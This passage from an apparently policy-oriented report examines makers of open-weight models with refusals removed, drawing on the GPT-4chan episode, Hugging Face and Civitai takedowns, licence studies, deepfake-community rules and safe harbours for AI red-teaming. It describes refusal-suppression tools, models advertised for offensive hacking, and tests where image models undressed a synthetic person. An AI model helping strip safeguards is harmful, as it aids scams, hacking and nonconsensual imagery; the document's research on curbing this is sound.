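People in these cases may have been judging what the makers did as well as who they were. R1 1776 answers questions about subjects such as Chinese politics, and hardly anyone outside the Chinese government thinks those answers are dangerous. Heretic suppresses refusals in general, including refusals to help with weapons. A person could reasonably welcome the first and fear the second without knowing anything about Perplexity or Weidmann. Ogles was worried about weapons of mass destruction, and that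 worry would be just as serious if a famous company had published the models.

Still, whether publishing a model is deviant doesn't depend only on what the model unlocks. China requires its developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", so R1 1776 breaks an official rule there, while in America it is a useful product. That fits Becker's argument that deviance depends on whose rules apply. Researchers could test how much the maker's identity also matters by showing volunteers the same description of a modified model and varying only whether it came from a well-known company, a named engineer or an anonymous account.

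### Whether labels have changed what makers do

No study has followed makers over time, so any claim about how labels affect them is inferred from studies of teenagers, drink-drivers and hackers. The limited evidence on timing does not suggest that condemnation caused the recent growth. The surge after Heretic's release began months before the demonstration in Congress, and Heretic made the work easier, which explains the surge better than stronger stigma does. Earlier criticism may have led some people to make more models, but totals cannot show whether it did.

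Public records would allow a better test. A researcher could find makers the press had criticized by name, match them with others who had published similar models at a similar rate, and compare how much each group published in the following months. If the criticized makers published more, that would be some evidence for labelling theory. But publicity also brings donations and requests, which could lead makers to publish more without changing how they see themselves.

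Most makers use pseudonyms, which weakens the comparison with a teenager in court, who takes the label home, to school and to every job interview. A pseudonymous maker can be notorious online without colleagues or family knowing, and can abandon the account if the name becomes a burden. Hartford and Weidmann used their real names and could not do that, so the theory should apply best to people like them. They are also the makers who said the most in their own defence before anyone punished them.

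## What happens when models are condemned or taken down

Yannic Kilcher, like Hartford and Weidmann, published a model under his own name, but he soon had to defend it against a public condemnation and a takedown. His 2022 case is unusually well documented, so it is a good place to start examining what such measures achieve.

Condemning a model or taking it down could have three effects. Casual users may give up because the model is harder to get, committed members of the community may make or share less, and people may come to believe that publishing such models is wrong. The first can easily happen alone, since someone who can't find a model hasn't necessarily changed their mind about it. Even so, people often treat evidence for one effect as evidence for the others.

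### GPT-4chan

Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained GPT-J, an open model, on 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, an anonymous forum known for racism and misogyny. GPT-J had no refusals to remove, so this was not safeguard removal, but the argument about publishing the result was much the same. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that ten bots running on the model posted about 30,000 times over two days, a tenth of all posts on the board, while users tried to work out who was behind them.

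On 3 June 2022, Kilcher released a video about the experiment and put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face, where people could download it or try it on the page. The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, quotes the model card's warning that the output would probably be offensive and its advice against using the model in the real world without strict limits. Kilcher did not release the code for the bots.

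In *Decision to Post*, on the model's page, KCramer asked why its creator had let it write so many posts unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that there was nothing wrong with making and testing such a model, but that not just anyone should be able to download it. Oakden-Rayner suggested copying medical research, where people who want sensitive data must describe their project and sign an agreement.

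Kilcher asked for an example of concrete harm from GPT-4chan that would have been impossible with other free models or "a simple database of swear words". This combines denial of injury with the claim that withholding the model would change nothing. He describes the project as a "prank" in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022) and argues that people on the 4chan board expect bots and foul language, which comes close to saying that there were no victims.

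Kilcher's challenge was partly fair, because nobody could name a victim, but the model had been public for only three days. Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, compared Kilcher's reply to releasing a malware toolkit and pointing out a few days later that no one had shown any damage. A model already trained to produce hate speech also saves work for anyone who wants to generate it, even if they could have started from GPT-J.

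Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but he thought researchers could learn from the model. He at first kept it online on condition that it carried clear warnings and that visitors could not run it on the page. Users objected that downloads were the greater danger, since anyone with the files could produce abuse in bulk. The company then rushed out a feature for restricting access to models and soon afterwards blocked GPT-4chan completely.

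By the time the model was taken down, people had downloaded it over 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. One user was glad to have got it running before "the arbiters of morality" stepped in. The takedown removed the easiest way for casual users to get the model, but it didn't affect people who already had the files. Nobody counted how many people used the copies.

On 21 June, after the model had been taken down, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's conduct, and 360 people had signed it by early July. Dustin Tran, a Google researcher, also opposed the unrestricted release, but he called a letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" (*Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, Analytics India Magazine). In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) asks whether there was an "AI community". The signatories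 mostly came from universities and technology companies, while the people they hoped to influence included thousands of hobbyists with no such ties. Defiance theory predicts that condemnation is most likely to backfire among people like these hobbyists.

Kilcher did taunt his critics at first, tweeting that they were "just mad I Rick rolled them" (tricked them). But he also told The Verge that if he had to criticize himself, it would mainly be for starting the project, and that he would focus on work that was better for the community. He later founded Open Assistant, a volunteer project that collected data for training open chatbots. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that other teams had used the data by the time the project closed in October 2023. Kilcher also stayed on Hugging Face, where his profile still listed the blocked model.

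Kilcher seems to be a committed person who changed what he does, but he is only one person. He announced the change within days, before the Stanford statement, and might have moved on anyway, since a prank like this is hard to repeat. There is less evidence that his beliefs changed, because he did not concede that the model had done harm. Some of his critics had roughly followed Braithwaite's recommendations. Kurenkov, for example, called the release unethical but praised Kilcher's other videos and encouraged readers to watch them.

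Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse for speaking out, and Kilcher condemned the abuse. The dispute also drew attention to the model. When Kurenkov wrote, the video had 143,000 views and was the fifth most popular on Kilcher's channel. Messages in Kilcher's chat group suggested that he had partly expected the criticism.

Another maker later published new models trained on 4chan posts, leaving out the "politically incorrect" board, and explained that nobody had made a serious 4chan model for a long time. The reaction to Kilcher may have discouraged others from making one, or there may have been little demand.

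### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face now has a content policy that allows it to delete content and suspend accounts, and allows users to complain about its decisions. The company also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it could probably act against modified models without rewriting its rules. These terms are from a version dated April 2025, archived by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, and still in force in October 2026.

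Modified models may escape the policy's ban on content designed for hacking, but another clause concerns the risk a model poses, regardless of what it was designed for. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot showed that removing refusals raises the risk of pro-terror material. Read literally, the clause could cover many modified models. But ConductAtlas seems to classify it as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone, and there is no sign that Hugging Face interprets it that broadly.

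In practice, Hugging Face may pay more attention to how makers advertise a model. In early October 2026 it removed a modified GLM-5.3 with a name indicating it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker's other modified GLM-5.3 was still available, although it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the maker's own tests. The maker also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, another powerful Chinese model, and had updated one of the remaining models within days of Stokel-Walker's article in November. Other makers' models for offensive hacking also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

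If the name was the problem, a maker can upload the same files under a duller one. A rule against such advertising still has some value, because people who want ransomware are drawn to a page that boasts of it and may not recognise a blander one, which would reduce casual misuse. The rule evidently did not stop this maker, and there is no evidence about what the maker now believes.

Hugging Face has also left up material that its policy clearly forbids, so its uneven enforcement does not mean that it approves of modified models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for generating pornographic images of female celebrities, all of which break the site's rules.

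The company's size is only a partial excuse. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), but only about 6,500 of them, roughly 0.2%, carried tags such as "abliterated" in July. A small team could review that many. Searching by tag would work only once, however, if makers responded by leaving off the tags.

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stokel-Walker thinks the deal makes Hugging Face's handling of modified models more pressing, and cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward wants people to raise the issue with Hugging Face. A company of Nvidia's size has a reputation and many business customers to protect. But it also sells the chips that open models run on, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, promises that the site will go on supporting open models from "every model builder". He mentions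 improving safety and model evaluation but not modified models. So far the pressure consists of questions from journalists and experts, and the rules have not changed.

### Why copies outlast the original

Deleting an original model does little once others have copied it. Other accounts on Hugging Face hold repackaged versions, and more copies exist in other registries and on home computers. People have also set up mirrors to keep deleted models available.

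10a Labs concludes that removing makers' models does not meaningfully reduce availability, which is right if a host deletes only the original. But all the copies that the study counted were also on Hugging Face, which could delete them along with the originals. The company would miss some, because not every copy records where it came from, and it could not delete copies on other sites or private computers. Still, the models persist partly because of how hosts usually enforce their rules, and hosts could enforce them differently.

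10a Labs considers the few large redistributors the main bottleneck in the supply. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies, while the originals come from more than a thousand makers. Developers mostly use the repackaged versions because uncompressed originals are inconvenient to run. Effort spent on a few redistributors should therefore affect more users than the same effort spent on makers.

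One of the three large redistributors, an account called Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models some time after March 2026. It had published 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs does not say whether the company removed the account or its owner closed it, so this may not have been enforcement. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but not how many. A researcher could find out how much the disappearance mattered by checking how many of the 936 copies other people have since replaced, and how quickly. If most were replaced within weeks, the large redistributors were convenient but not essential.

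Others would probably replace a banned redistributor quickly. 10a Labs attributes the concentration to semi-automated systems, teamwork and taking requests, none of which requires rare skills. About a thousand other accounts already do some of the same work. Deleting whole accounts would also do ordinary users a lot of harm. The third-largest redistributor had made 364 copies of modified models among more than 26,000 conversions, so a ban would remove about 70 other models for every modified one. A host would do better to delete individual models than whole accounts.

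The study's figures on applications suggest that removing a model from a single registry may also affect mostly casual users. Among the 1,643 applications, 43% mention one registry that installs a model with a single command, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 10a Labs thinks the Dolphin models are popular with developers mainly because the registry offers them by default. If the registry dropped them, a developer who had picked Dolphin because it was easy might pick something else, but one who specifically wanted a model that never refuses could follow a slightly longer set of instructions.

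### Lessons from Reddit

No one has measured what happens to users of modified models after a takedown, but researchers have studied banned forums on Reddit. In 2015 the site closed several for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, which was racist. Many people expected the members to take their abuse to other parts of the site.

In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) used over 100 million posts and comments to study the effects of Reddit's ban on two forums. They listed the hateful terms typical of those forums and tracked how often members used them elsewhere on Reddit before and after the ban. They then compared these members with similar users. More of the members' accounts became inactive than expected. Members who stayed cut their use of hateful terms by at least 80%, and use of those terms did not increase significantly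 in the forums they moved to.

This is good evidence that a ban can reduce what committed members do on the site that imposes it. It doesn't show what people who left did on other sites. It is also weak evidence of changed beliefs, since someone may stop using a slur only because people around them object or because nobody is left to share the joke.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resented women over their own lack of sexual relationships. Both shrank after the move, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. This is evidence against the common objection that a ban only moves a community somewhere else.

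But the language on the new Trump site became more hostile and showed more of the signs that the researchers associated with radicalisation. The comparison covers two communities, and only one showed this change. The average may have risen because mild members left or because those who remained became more extreme, and what people write is an indirect guide to what they believe. Still, the result suggests that a ban can shrink a group while making what is left of it worse.

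These results apply better to makers than to users. Losing members damages a forum for everyone who stays, but a downloaded model works just as well after its page has gone, and its owner doesn't need other people to use it. Makers, however, get likes, downloads and requests on Hugging Face. If that attention is part of why they publish, some would probably stop rather than move to an obscure site. Newcomers would also be less likely to come across the models. The committed makers who did move might end up mixing only with each other, away from the researchers and ordinary programmers who now use the same site and sometimes criticise them.

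### When the payments stop

A few weeks of trouble with payments in 2025 did more to change the rules at Civitai, a site for sharing AI models that generate images, than two years of criticism had. Journalists had been criticising the site since 2023 because people used its models to make pornography of real women without their consent. In the spring of 2025, card payment companies put pressure on Civitai over its sexual content, and it tightened its rules. Its card processor cut it off in May anyway, and within days Civitai banned models of real people. Money was not the only pressure, because a new American law against publishing intimate deepfakes had just been enacted.

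Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban. They gave a list of these to a reporter, who used it to look for copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that about 5,000 were on Hugging Face. That is at most about a tenth of the deleted models, although others may have been on sites the reporter did not check.

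Casual visitors to Civitai could no longer come across 50,000 of the models, though someone determined to find a particular one might still have succeeded. Some committed members carried on by uploading models to Hugging Face, but without figures for how many new models they made, we can't tell whether their activity fell overall. Nothing in the episode suggests that anyone changed their mind. Civitai needed to take payments, so it had a reason to change the rules whether or not its staff or users agreed with the critics.

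Payment companies could put similar pressure on businesses such as Venice.ai and Abliteration, but it isn't clear that they should. They would be deciding what AI the public may use, with no more accountability than the developers whose refusals the makers call censorship. A processor that wants to avoid risk also has little reason to distinguish a security tester from a criminal. Payment companies have much less power over hobbyists, because most makers give their models away. At most, a processor could put pressure on the sites that host them.

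## Licences, warnings and rules inside open model communities

Most makers charge nothing and break no law, so payment companies and courts have little power over them. Other programmers may have more, through norms, which are rules that the members of a group enforce on each other. If a maker publishes a model that goes too far and other members notice, they may stop praising and recommending the maker's work. If that fails, the group can exclude the maker from something useful, such as its chat server or technical help.

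In Bossler's survey, the disapproval of people they knew deterred students more than the threat of official punishment did, which gives some reason to think that disapproval within a community could work too. But members have to know about the disapproval and lose something because of it. That is more likely when they can picture a victim, when the group controls something they need, and when everyone can see the group enforce its rules.

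### Rules in a deepfake project

The most detailed study of such rules concerns deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another person's body. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 11 men involved with an open-source program for making deepfakes, including developers, moderators and users. The company Deeptrace had estimated in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The project's leaders publicly opposed that use, and the researchers chose the project because its community was unusually willing to discuss ethics. A project leader posted the invitation to take part, so people who disliked the rules may have been less likely to volunteer.

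The program had no refusals to remove, but its contributors, like makers of modified models, had published something that anyone could use and that they could not take back. Several blamed the licence, the GNU General Public License, which lets people run a program for any purpose and requires published versions of it to carry the same terms. One leader regretted having so little control, although he had helped choose the licence. By then it was practically impossible to change, because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to consent.

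The leaders also considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes, but decided that anyone could delete them from the code. One leader thought a filter would make things worse because somebody would publish a copy of the program without it, everyone would switch to the copy, and the new group would have no moderators or ethical rules. Another participant disagreed, arguing that people who want pornography mostly want a quick result and that only very good programmers could remove the filter.

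Language models offer a partial test of that disagreement, since refusals are also a safeguard that people can remove. As the leader predicted, people published versions without refusals. Users who couldn't remove the safeguard themselves could then download one of these versions. But most users did not switch, judging by Sokhansanj's download figures, so a removable safeguard can still affect most of a model's users.

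The contributors gave several of the same excuses as makers of modified models. They compared the program to paint or Photoshop and said that others would build it anyway. Some added that people would benefit from more deepfakes because they would learn not to trust videos.

The leaders nevertheless refused to help anyone who wanted to make pornography, and banned people who asked. On the chat server, where more than 500 users were often online at once, even discussing sexual content led to an immediate ban. One leader did not object to pornography itself but supported the blanket rule because he could not tell whether the person in a video was a consenting wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter, and did not want to spend time finding out. Another said, "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you".

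This solved a problem that had seemed insoluble under the licence. Free software gives everyone the right to run a program but not the right to a volunteer's help, so the leaders could refuse to assist with uses they found wrong without giving up their principles.

They enforced their rules less strictly when doing so would have hurt the project. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. The reports helped him fix bugs, so he tried not to read those details, though he admitted that one could argue he should ban those users.

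Outside pressure was one reason for the rules. After news reports linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google dropped it from search results and GitHub put it behind a login page. A leader said the public statements were a response to this. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page. The leaders thought the restrictions were unfair because a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and apparently faced none. Another leader admitted that he would not feel particularly bad about misuse, but would mind if a notorious video carried the project's name.

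Participants also had moral reasons. Many spoke about consent, and one judged a video by whether he would show it to his mother. Some, however, thought it acceptable to make pornography of a person without consent as long as nobody else saw it. Despite these disagreements, the group could enforce one rule because it was simpler than its members' opinions.

Widder and colleagues say that these efforts had clear effects, but their evidence is that users approved of the rules and thought the leaders were doing all they could. Nobody measured whether people made less pornography with the program. People the leaders banned could still use it, and others could keep quiet about what they wanted.

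Refusing help probably mattered most to beginners, because the program took a lot of manual work to set up. Refusing help would matter less for modified language models, which people can install with a single command.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers who want to limit what strangers do with a model can put the limits in its licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* proposed this in 2020 and presented licences as a way to create norms of responsible behaviour as well as to enforce them in court. The resulting Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use and alter a model but forbid a list of harmful uses.

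Licences that restrict how a model may be used spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted 209 models with such licences on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24% of all models with a licence. The four adopters they interviewed wanted to share their work but worried about misuse. However, much of the growth came from a few popular projects, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the models that other people derived from them. Anyone who alters Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so many of the 41,700 models may have these licences more because they were required than because the developers believed in them.

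By 2025 the licences' share had fallen to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. The number of models under these licences had nearly doubled, to about 78,000, but the number under other licences had grown much faster.

The restrictions also have little to do with removing safeguards. The 2024 study sorted the clauses of seven licences into 22 types. Six of the seven forbade exploiting or harming children, and nearly all had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. None of the 22 types banned removing refusals. A maker could probably publish a modified version of a model under one of these licences without breaking those clauses, as long as the original restrictions came with it. A user who then wrote scam messages would break the licence, but nobody would know. McDuff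 and colleagues acknowledge that software can detect when someone is using a model but is much worse at detecting what they are using it for.

The restrictions also don't seem to put makers off. By 10a Labs' figures, about 30% of the modified models it found derive from Meta's Llama family (57% × 52%), whose licence forbids some uses. Another 30% derive from Alibaba's Qwen family (38% × 80%), which McDuff and colleagues list among the prominent families without such restrictions. Llama might still have attracted more makers without its terms.

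Many programmers reject these licences on principle. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that the Free Software Foundation opposes even a ban on using software for torture. The foundation argues that such a ban would be unenforceable, and that nobody could comply with everyone's rules if all developers added their own moral restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, accepts that "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Makers who share this view will think a restriction on use violates their community's norms, so they are unlikely to feel ashamed of ignoring it.

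### How the terms get lost

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to a model's licence terms when developers build it into an application. It compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the GitHub applications that used them, across 362,424 pairs. In 128,568 pairs (35.5%), the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because the developer had chosen a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. The table shows how often the application kept the same kind of licence as the model.

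| Model's licence | Main condition | Applications that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Give credit and include the licence | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Share altered versions on the same terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | Do not use it commercially | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | A weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | Avoid the listed uses | 0.4% |

The last figure measures only licence wording, and a developer who leaves out a clause against harassment may never harass anyone. Many applications also fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, so its terms may still be on the model's own page. The number of conflicts also depends on the rules a researcher applies. Under the European Union's standard comparison of licences, which does not cover AI-specific restrictions, only 3.2% of pairs conflicted.

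The developers were probably careless more often than defiant. They could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for the application. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found similar neglect of permissive licences, which impose almost no conditions. Of the models labelled with one, 95.8% did not include the licence's text. Even when a model had all the right documents, only 5.75% of applications kept its copyright notice, and it is hard to see that omission as a moral objection.

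The same study shows that programmers can follow such rules. On GitHub, where including a licence file is an old convention, 74.2% of the applications had complete documents of their own, compared with 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face.

Copyleft survived about 60 times as often as the AI-specific restrictions. Programmers have known for decades what copyleft requires, and they can see a breach by looking at a public file. They can also easily imagine the person wronged, another programmer who gave work away on a condition. None of this applies to a clause about what unknown users might do in private. But developers who already like copyleft may seek out copyleft models, so the licence may not explain the whole difference.

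Licence terms can also be lost within Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how models there derive from earlier ones, and found that licences tended to become less restrictive from one model to the next. A developer who builds an application on a later model may therefore never see the original restrictions.

### Limits that nearly everyone accepts

Sexual material involving children is the closest these communities come to an agreed limit. Hugging Face's policy bans it, along with sexual content depicting people without their consent, and even Abliteration refuses to produce it. But a maker who uses a tool that suppresses all refusals also removes the refusal to produce this material, unless they train it back in.

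Despite agreement on the limit, few developers have built it into their tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, found that only 3% of the image and video tools they examined on Hugging Face checked their output for forbidden content, and none checked what users asked for.

The tools were Spaces, which are demonstrations that run in a web browser, not downloadable models. In June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They then used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to search the code of those that produced images or video for checks that the developer had added. This method would miss any safeguard inside the underlying model, and GLM-5.2 may have made mistakes. The researchers also left out private and restricted Spaces, whose developers may be more careful. The 3% figure therefore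 does not mean that the other 97% will produce abusive images.

Many image-editing Spaces would probably undress a person in a photograph if asked. The researchers tested nine models behind prominent Spaces by asking each to make the person in a picture topless. The picture was AI-generated so that no real person was involved. Seven of the models did so at the first request.

These tools were also among the best-liked on the site, so the lack of a filter evidently did not stop users from approving of them. Most users could not have known the filter was missing without reading the code. A norm is unlikely to work when people cannot easily see who is breaking it.

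Some people replied that Hugging Face cannot moderate programs that its users write. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) responded in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* by building a system that finds Spaces capable of undressing people. It compares the face in the original picture with the face in the result and checks whether the result is sexual. They note that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used the same software framework, which makes most of them easy to test automatically. The system would miss some abuse, such as celebrity fakes made without an original picture, but it shows that Hugging Face could enforce this part of its policy much better.

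Outsiders are again applying much of the pressure. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban, effective 2 December, on AI tools for making such images. Hugging Face gives new regulation as one reason for creating *ncii-light-guard-v01*, a filter that scores image-editing requests for this kind of abuse. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities after the AI Forensics report.

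### Whether warnings and forms change anything

AI Forensics also produced some of the only direct evidence on warnings. Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week and posted a notice to warn users not to submit personal information or anything they had no right to use. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image.

The Spaces were not advertised as sexual, but 73% of the 1,081 different requests were sexual. Most of these were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and about 50 concerned a child.

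The notice did not stop these people, but it may have stopped others. The study had no comparison group of Spaces without a notice, and the notice did not mention sexual images. The researchers chose not to record anything that would identify users, so they could not count them. A few persistent users could account for many of the requests, since someone who got an error message may have tried again in different words.

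Researchers could easily run a better experiment with the same design. They could set up identical Spaces, randomly show each visitor no notice, a general disclaimer or a specific warning about the person in the picture, and count abusive requests. They could also add a form asking visitors to confirm that the person had agreed.

An access form on Hugging Face can do slightly more than a warning, because it connects a download to an account and can let the model's owner turn people away. But a person can open an account under a false name, and anyone who gets the files can publish a copy without the form. That copy may reach far more people than the original page. Nobody appears to have measured whether these forms reduce misuse.

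There is better evidence that warnings protect whoever publishes them. A user of the deepfake program told Widder and colleagues that its public statement was a good idea because it would keep the media from thinking the programmers were trying to help blackmailers. This doesn't make the statement insincere, since the leaders also banned people and refused to help them. But many model cards carry warnings without any such enforcement. Those warnings move responsibility to the user, and there is hardly any evidence that they do more.

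### When helping people is the norm

Redistributors who take requests already follow a strong norm of helping people who ask. They please the person who asked by agreeing, and may look unfriendly if they refuse. To restrain them, a community would have to persuade them that some requests deserve a refusal.

Redistributors have more power to enforce such a rule than most makers do, because so many people rely on their converted copies. If the largest accounts declined to convert models that their makers advertise for hacking, those models would probably lose some users. Requests for conversions are public, so a redistributor could also explain each refusal where other people making requests could read it.

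A request to convert a model gives people no victim to picture, because it contains only the model's name. When a member of the deepfake project asked for help with pornography, he or she often had a particular woman in mind, and the leaders could imagine her. Nobody discussing a conversion knows the person a scammer might later call, and most people who download the copy will never harm anybody.

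Automation makes it harder to apply a rule about which models to convert. 10a Labs describes one redistributor as a three-person service that converts models automatically, so perhaps nobody looks at each one. Another is a community of about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers. That group could more easily adopt a rule, because its members can discuss it and the group can expel people who break it. A person whose request the group declined could still ask someone else.

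Redistributors could nevertheless do as the deepfake project's leaders did, and accept that people are free to run whatever they like while declining to do the work for them. A rule against only those models whose makers advertise them for attacks or for sexual material about children would leave nearly all their work unchanged.

Some may already do this. A researcher could read the public requests to the largest redistributor to see how often it refuses, whether its reasons are technical or moral, and how other users react.

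## Bounties, safe harbours and direct engagement

Community rules, takedowns and criticism are meant to stop people from doing something. Another approach is to offer people with the same skills something else to do. They can report flaws for money, test a company's models with its permission or, if they are young and in trouble with the police, learn to use their skills legally. Security companies and police forces have long experience with such offers, but mostly with people who break into other people's computers, whereas makers of modified models alter files that a developer has given them.

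### From legal threats to bounties

In the 1990s, someone who found a flaw in a company's software could report it privately, but the company might ignore them or threaten to sue. They could also publish it, which put pressure on the company but told criminals about the flaw. After years of argument, much of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the finder may then publish.

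In 1995, Netscape offered rewards to people who reported flaws in its early web browser. Many companies now run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for such reports.

The law took longer to adjust. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites legal threats and lawsuits against academics from 2001 to 2021. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. *From Criminal to Crucial Participation* describes a similar change in the Netherlands, where volunteers have looked for flaws in computer systems since the 1980s. The authorities first treated them as criminals and now rely on them, although some institutions are still hostile.

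The Dutch volunteers were disclosing flaws all along, and the biggest change was in how the authorities saw them. To gain respectability the same way, makers of modified models would have to change what they do, because at present they publish a product and report nothing.

### Who takes the money

The evidence on who takes part in legal hacking is thin, and some of it suggests that participants would have behaved well anyway. *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* is based on interviews with 15 hackers who were under 18 when they began looking for flaws to report. They had an early interest in computers, wanted to make systems safer and saw reporting flaws as a moral duty. Because the study covers only ethical hackers, it cannot show whether a bounty would have changed the minds of people who turned to illegal hacking. The University at Buffalo's survey of students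 found that interest in legal and illegal hacking often went together, which gives some reason to think that a bounty might have.

Bounties pay too little to compete with successful crime. The security company Sophos has run a public bounty since December 2017. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, it has paid a total of $599,695 for 1,343 flaws, out of 7,091 reports. That is about $450 for each flaw it paid for, and four reports in five earned nothing. The two men accused of running vDOS, a website that sold attacks on other websites, made slightly more than Sophos's whole total in two years. (That figure is the journalist Brian Krebs's estimate, which Collier, Thomas and colleagues repeat in *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study of such sites.)

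Most makers of modified models give their work away, so even a $450 bounty would pay more than they earn from it now. But people who work for free probably have reasons other than money, and a bounty would have to appeal to those too.

### Protecting people who test AI

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice has to ask it for some, and that usually breaks the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They propose two promises that developers should make:

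- A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws.
- A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for doing so.

Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies. Alternatively, a company could decide for itself, but explain each suspension and let the researcher appeal.

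They also describe less visible effects of the current rules. Some researchers choose safer subjects, and some share their most sensitive findings only with friends. Access to company programmes seems to depend partly on knowing people who work there. These observations come from informal conversations among the 23 researchers and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protections they propose. The observations are evidence that the problem exists, but they don't establish how common it is.

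Three members of the group, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, took the proposal to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). They pointed out that Congress already encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research. In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues also proposed standard flaw reports and a system for sharing them, since several companies' models may have the same weakness.

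By 2026 the protections were still largely voluntary. That January, HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, launched a standard promise that AI developers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. In its *Safe Harbor* rules, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises people to ask first when they are unsure.

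Government protection is narrower. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a model gives dangerous advice may therefore carry more legal risk than testing whether it leaks passwords. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept closer control of outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, and some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks people who find a security flaw to go no further than proving it exists, and to notify the company before publishing. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing.

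Makers of modified models have little need for safe harbours, because they don't need an account that the developer could suspend and usually have its permission to alter the model. The protections also depend on good faith, which the Justice Department defines partly as working in a way "designed to avoid any harm". Arditi's private experiments on refusal would probably qualify, but publishing a modified model for anyone to use almost certainly would not.

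Safe harbours could weaken one legitimate reason for removing safeguards. Longpre and colleagues say researchers would prefer to test the closed models that millions of people use, but often need to see inside a model or compare it with a version from before its safety training. Developers of closed models rarely allow either. If they allowed this under an agreement, some researchers would have less need to alter an open-weight model.

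### Contests, and an argument about data

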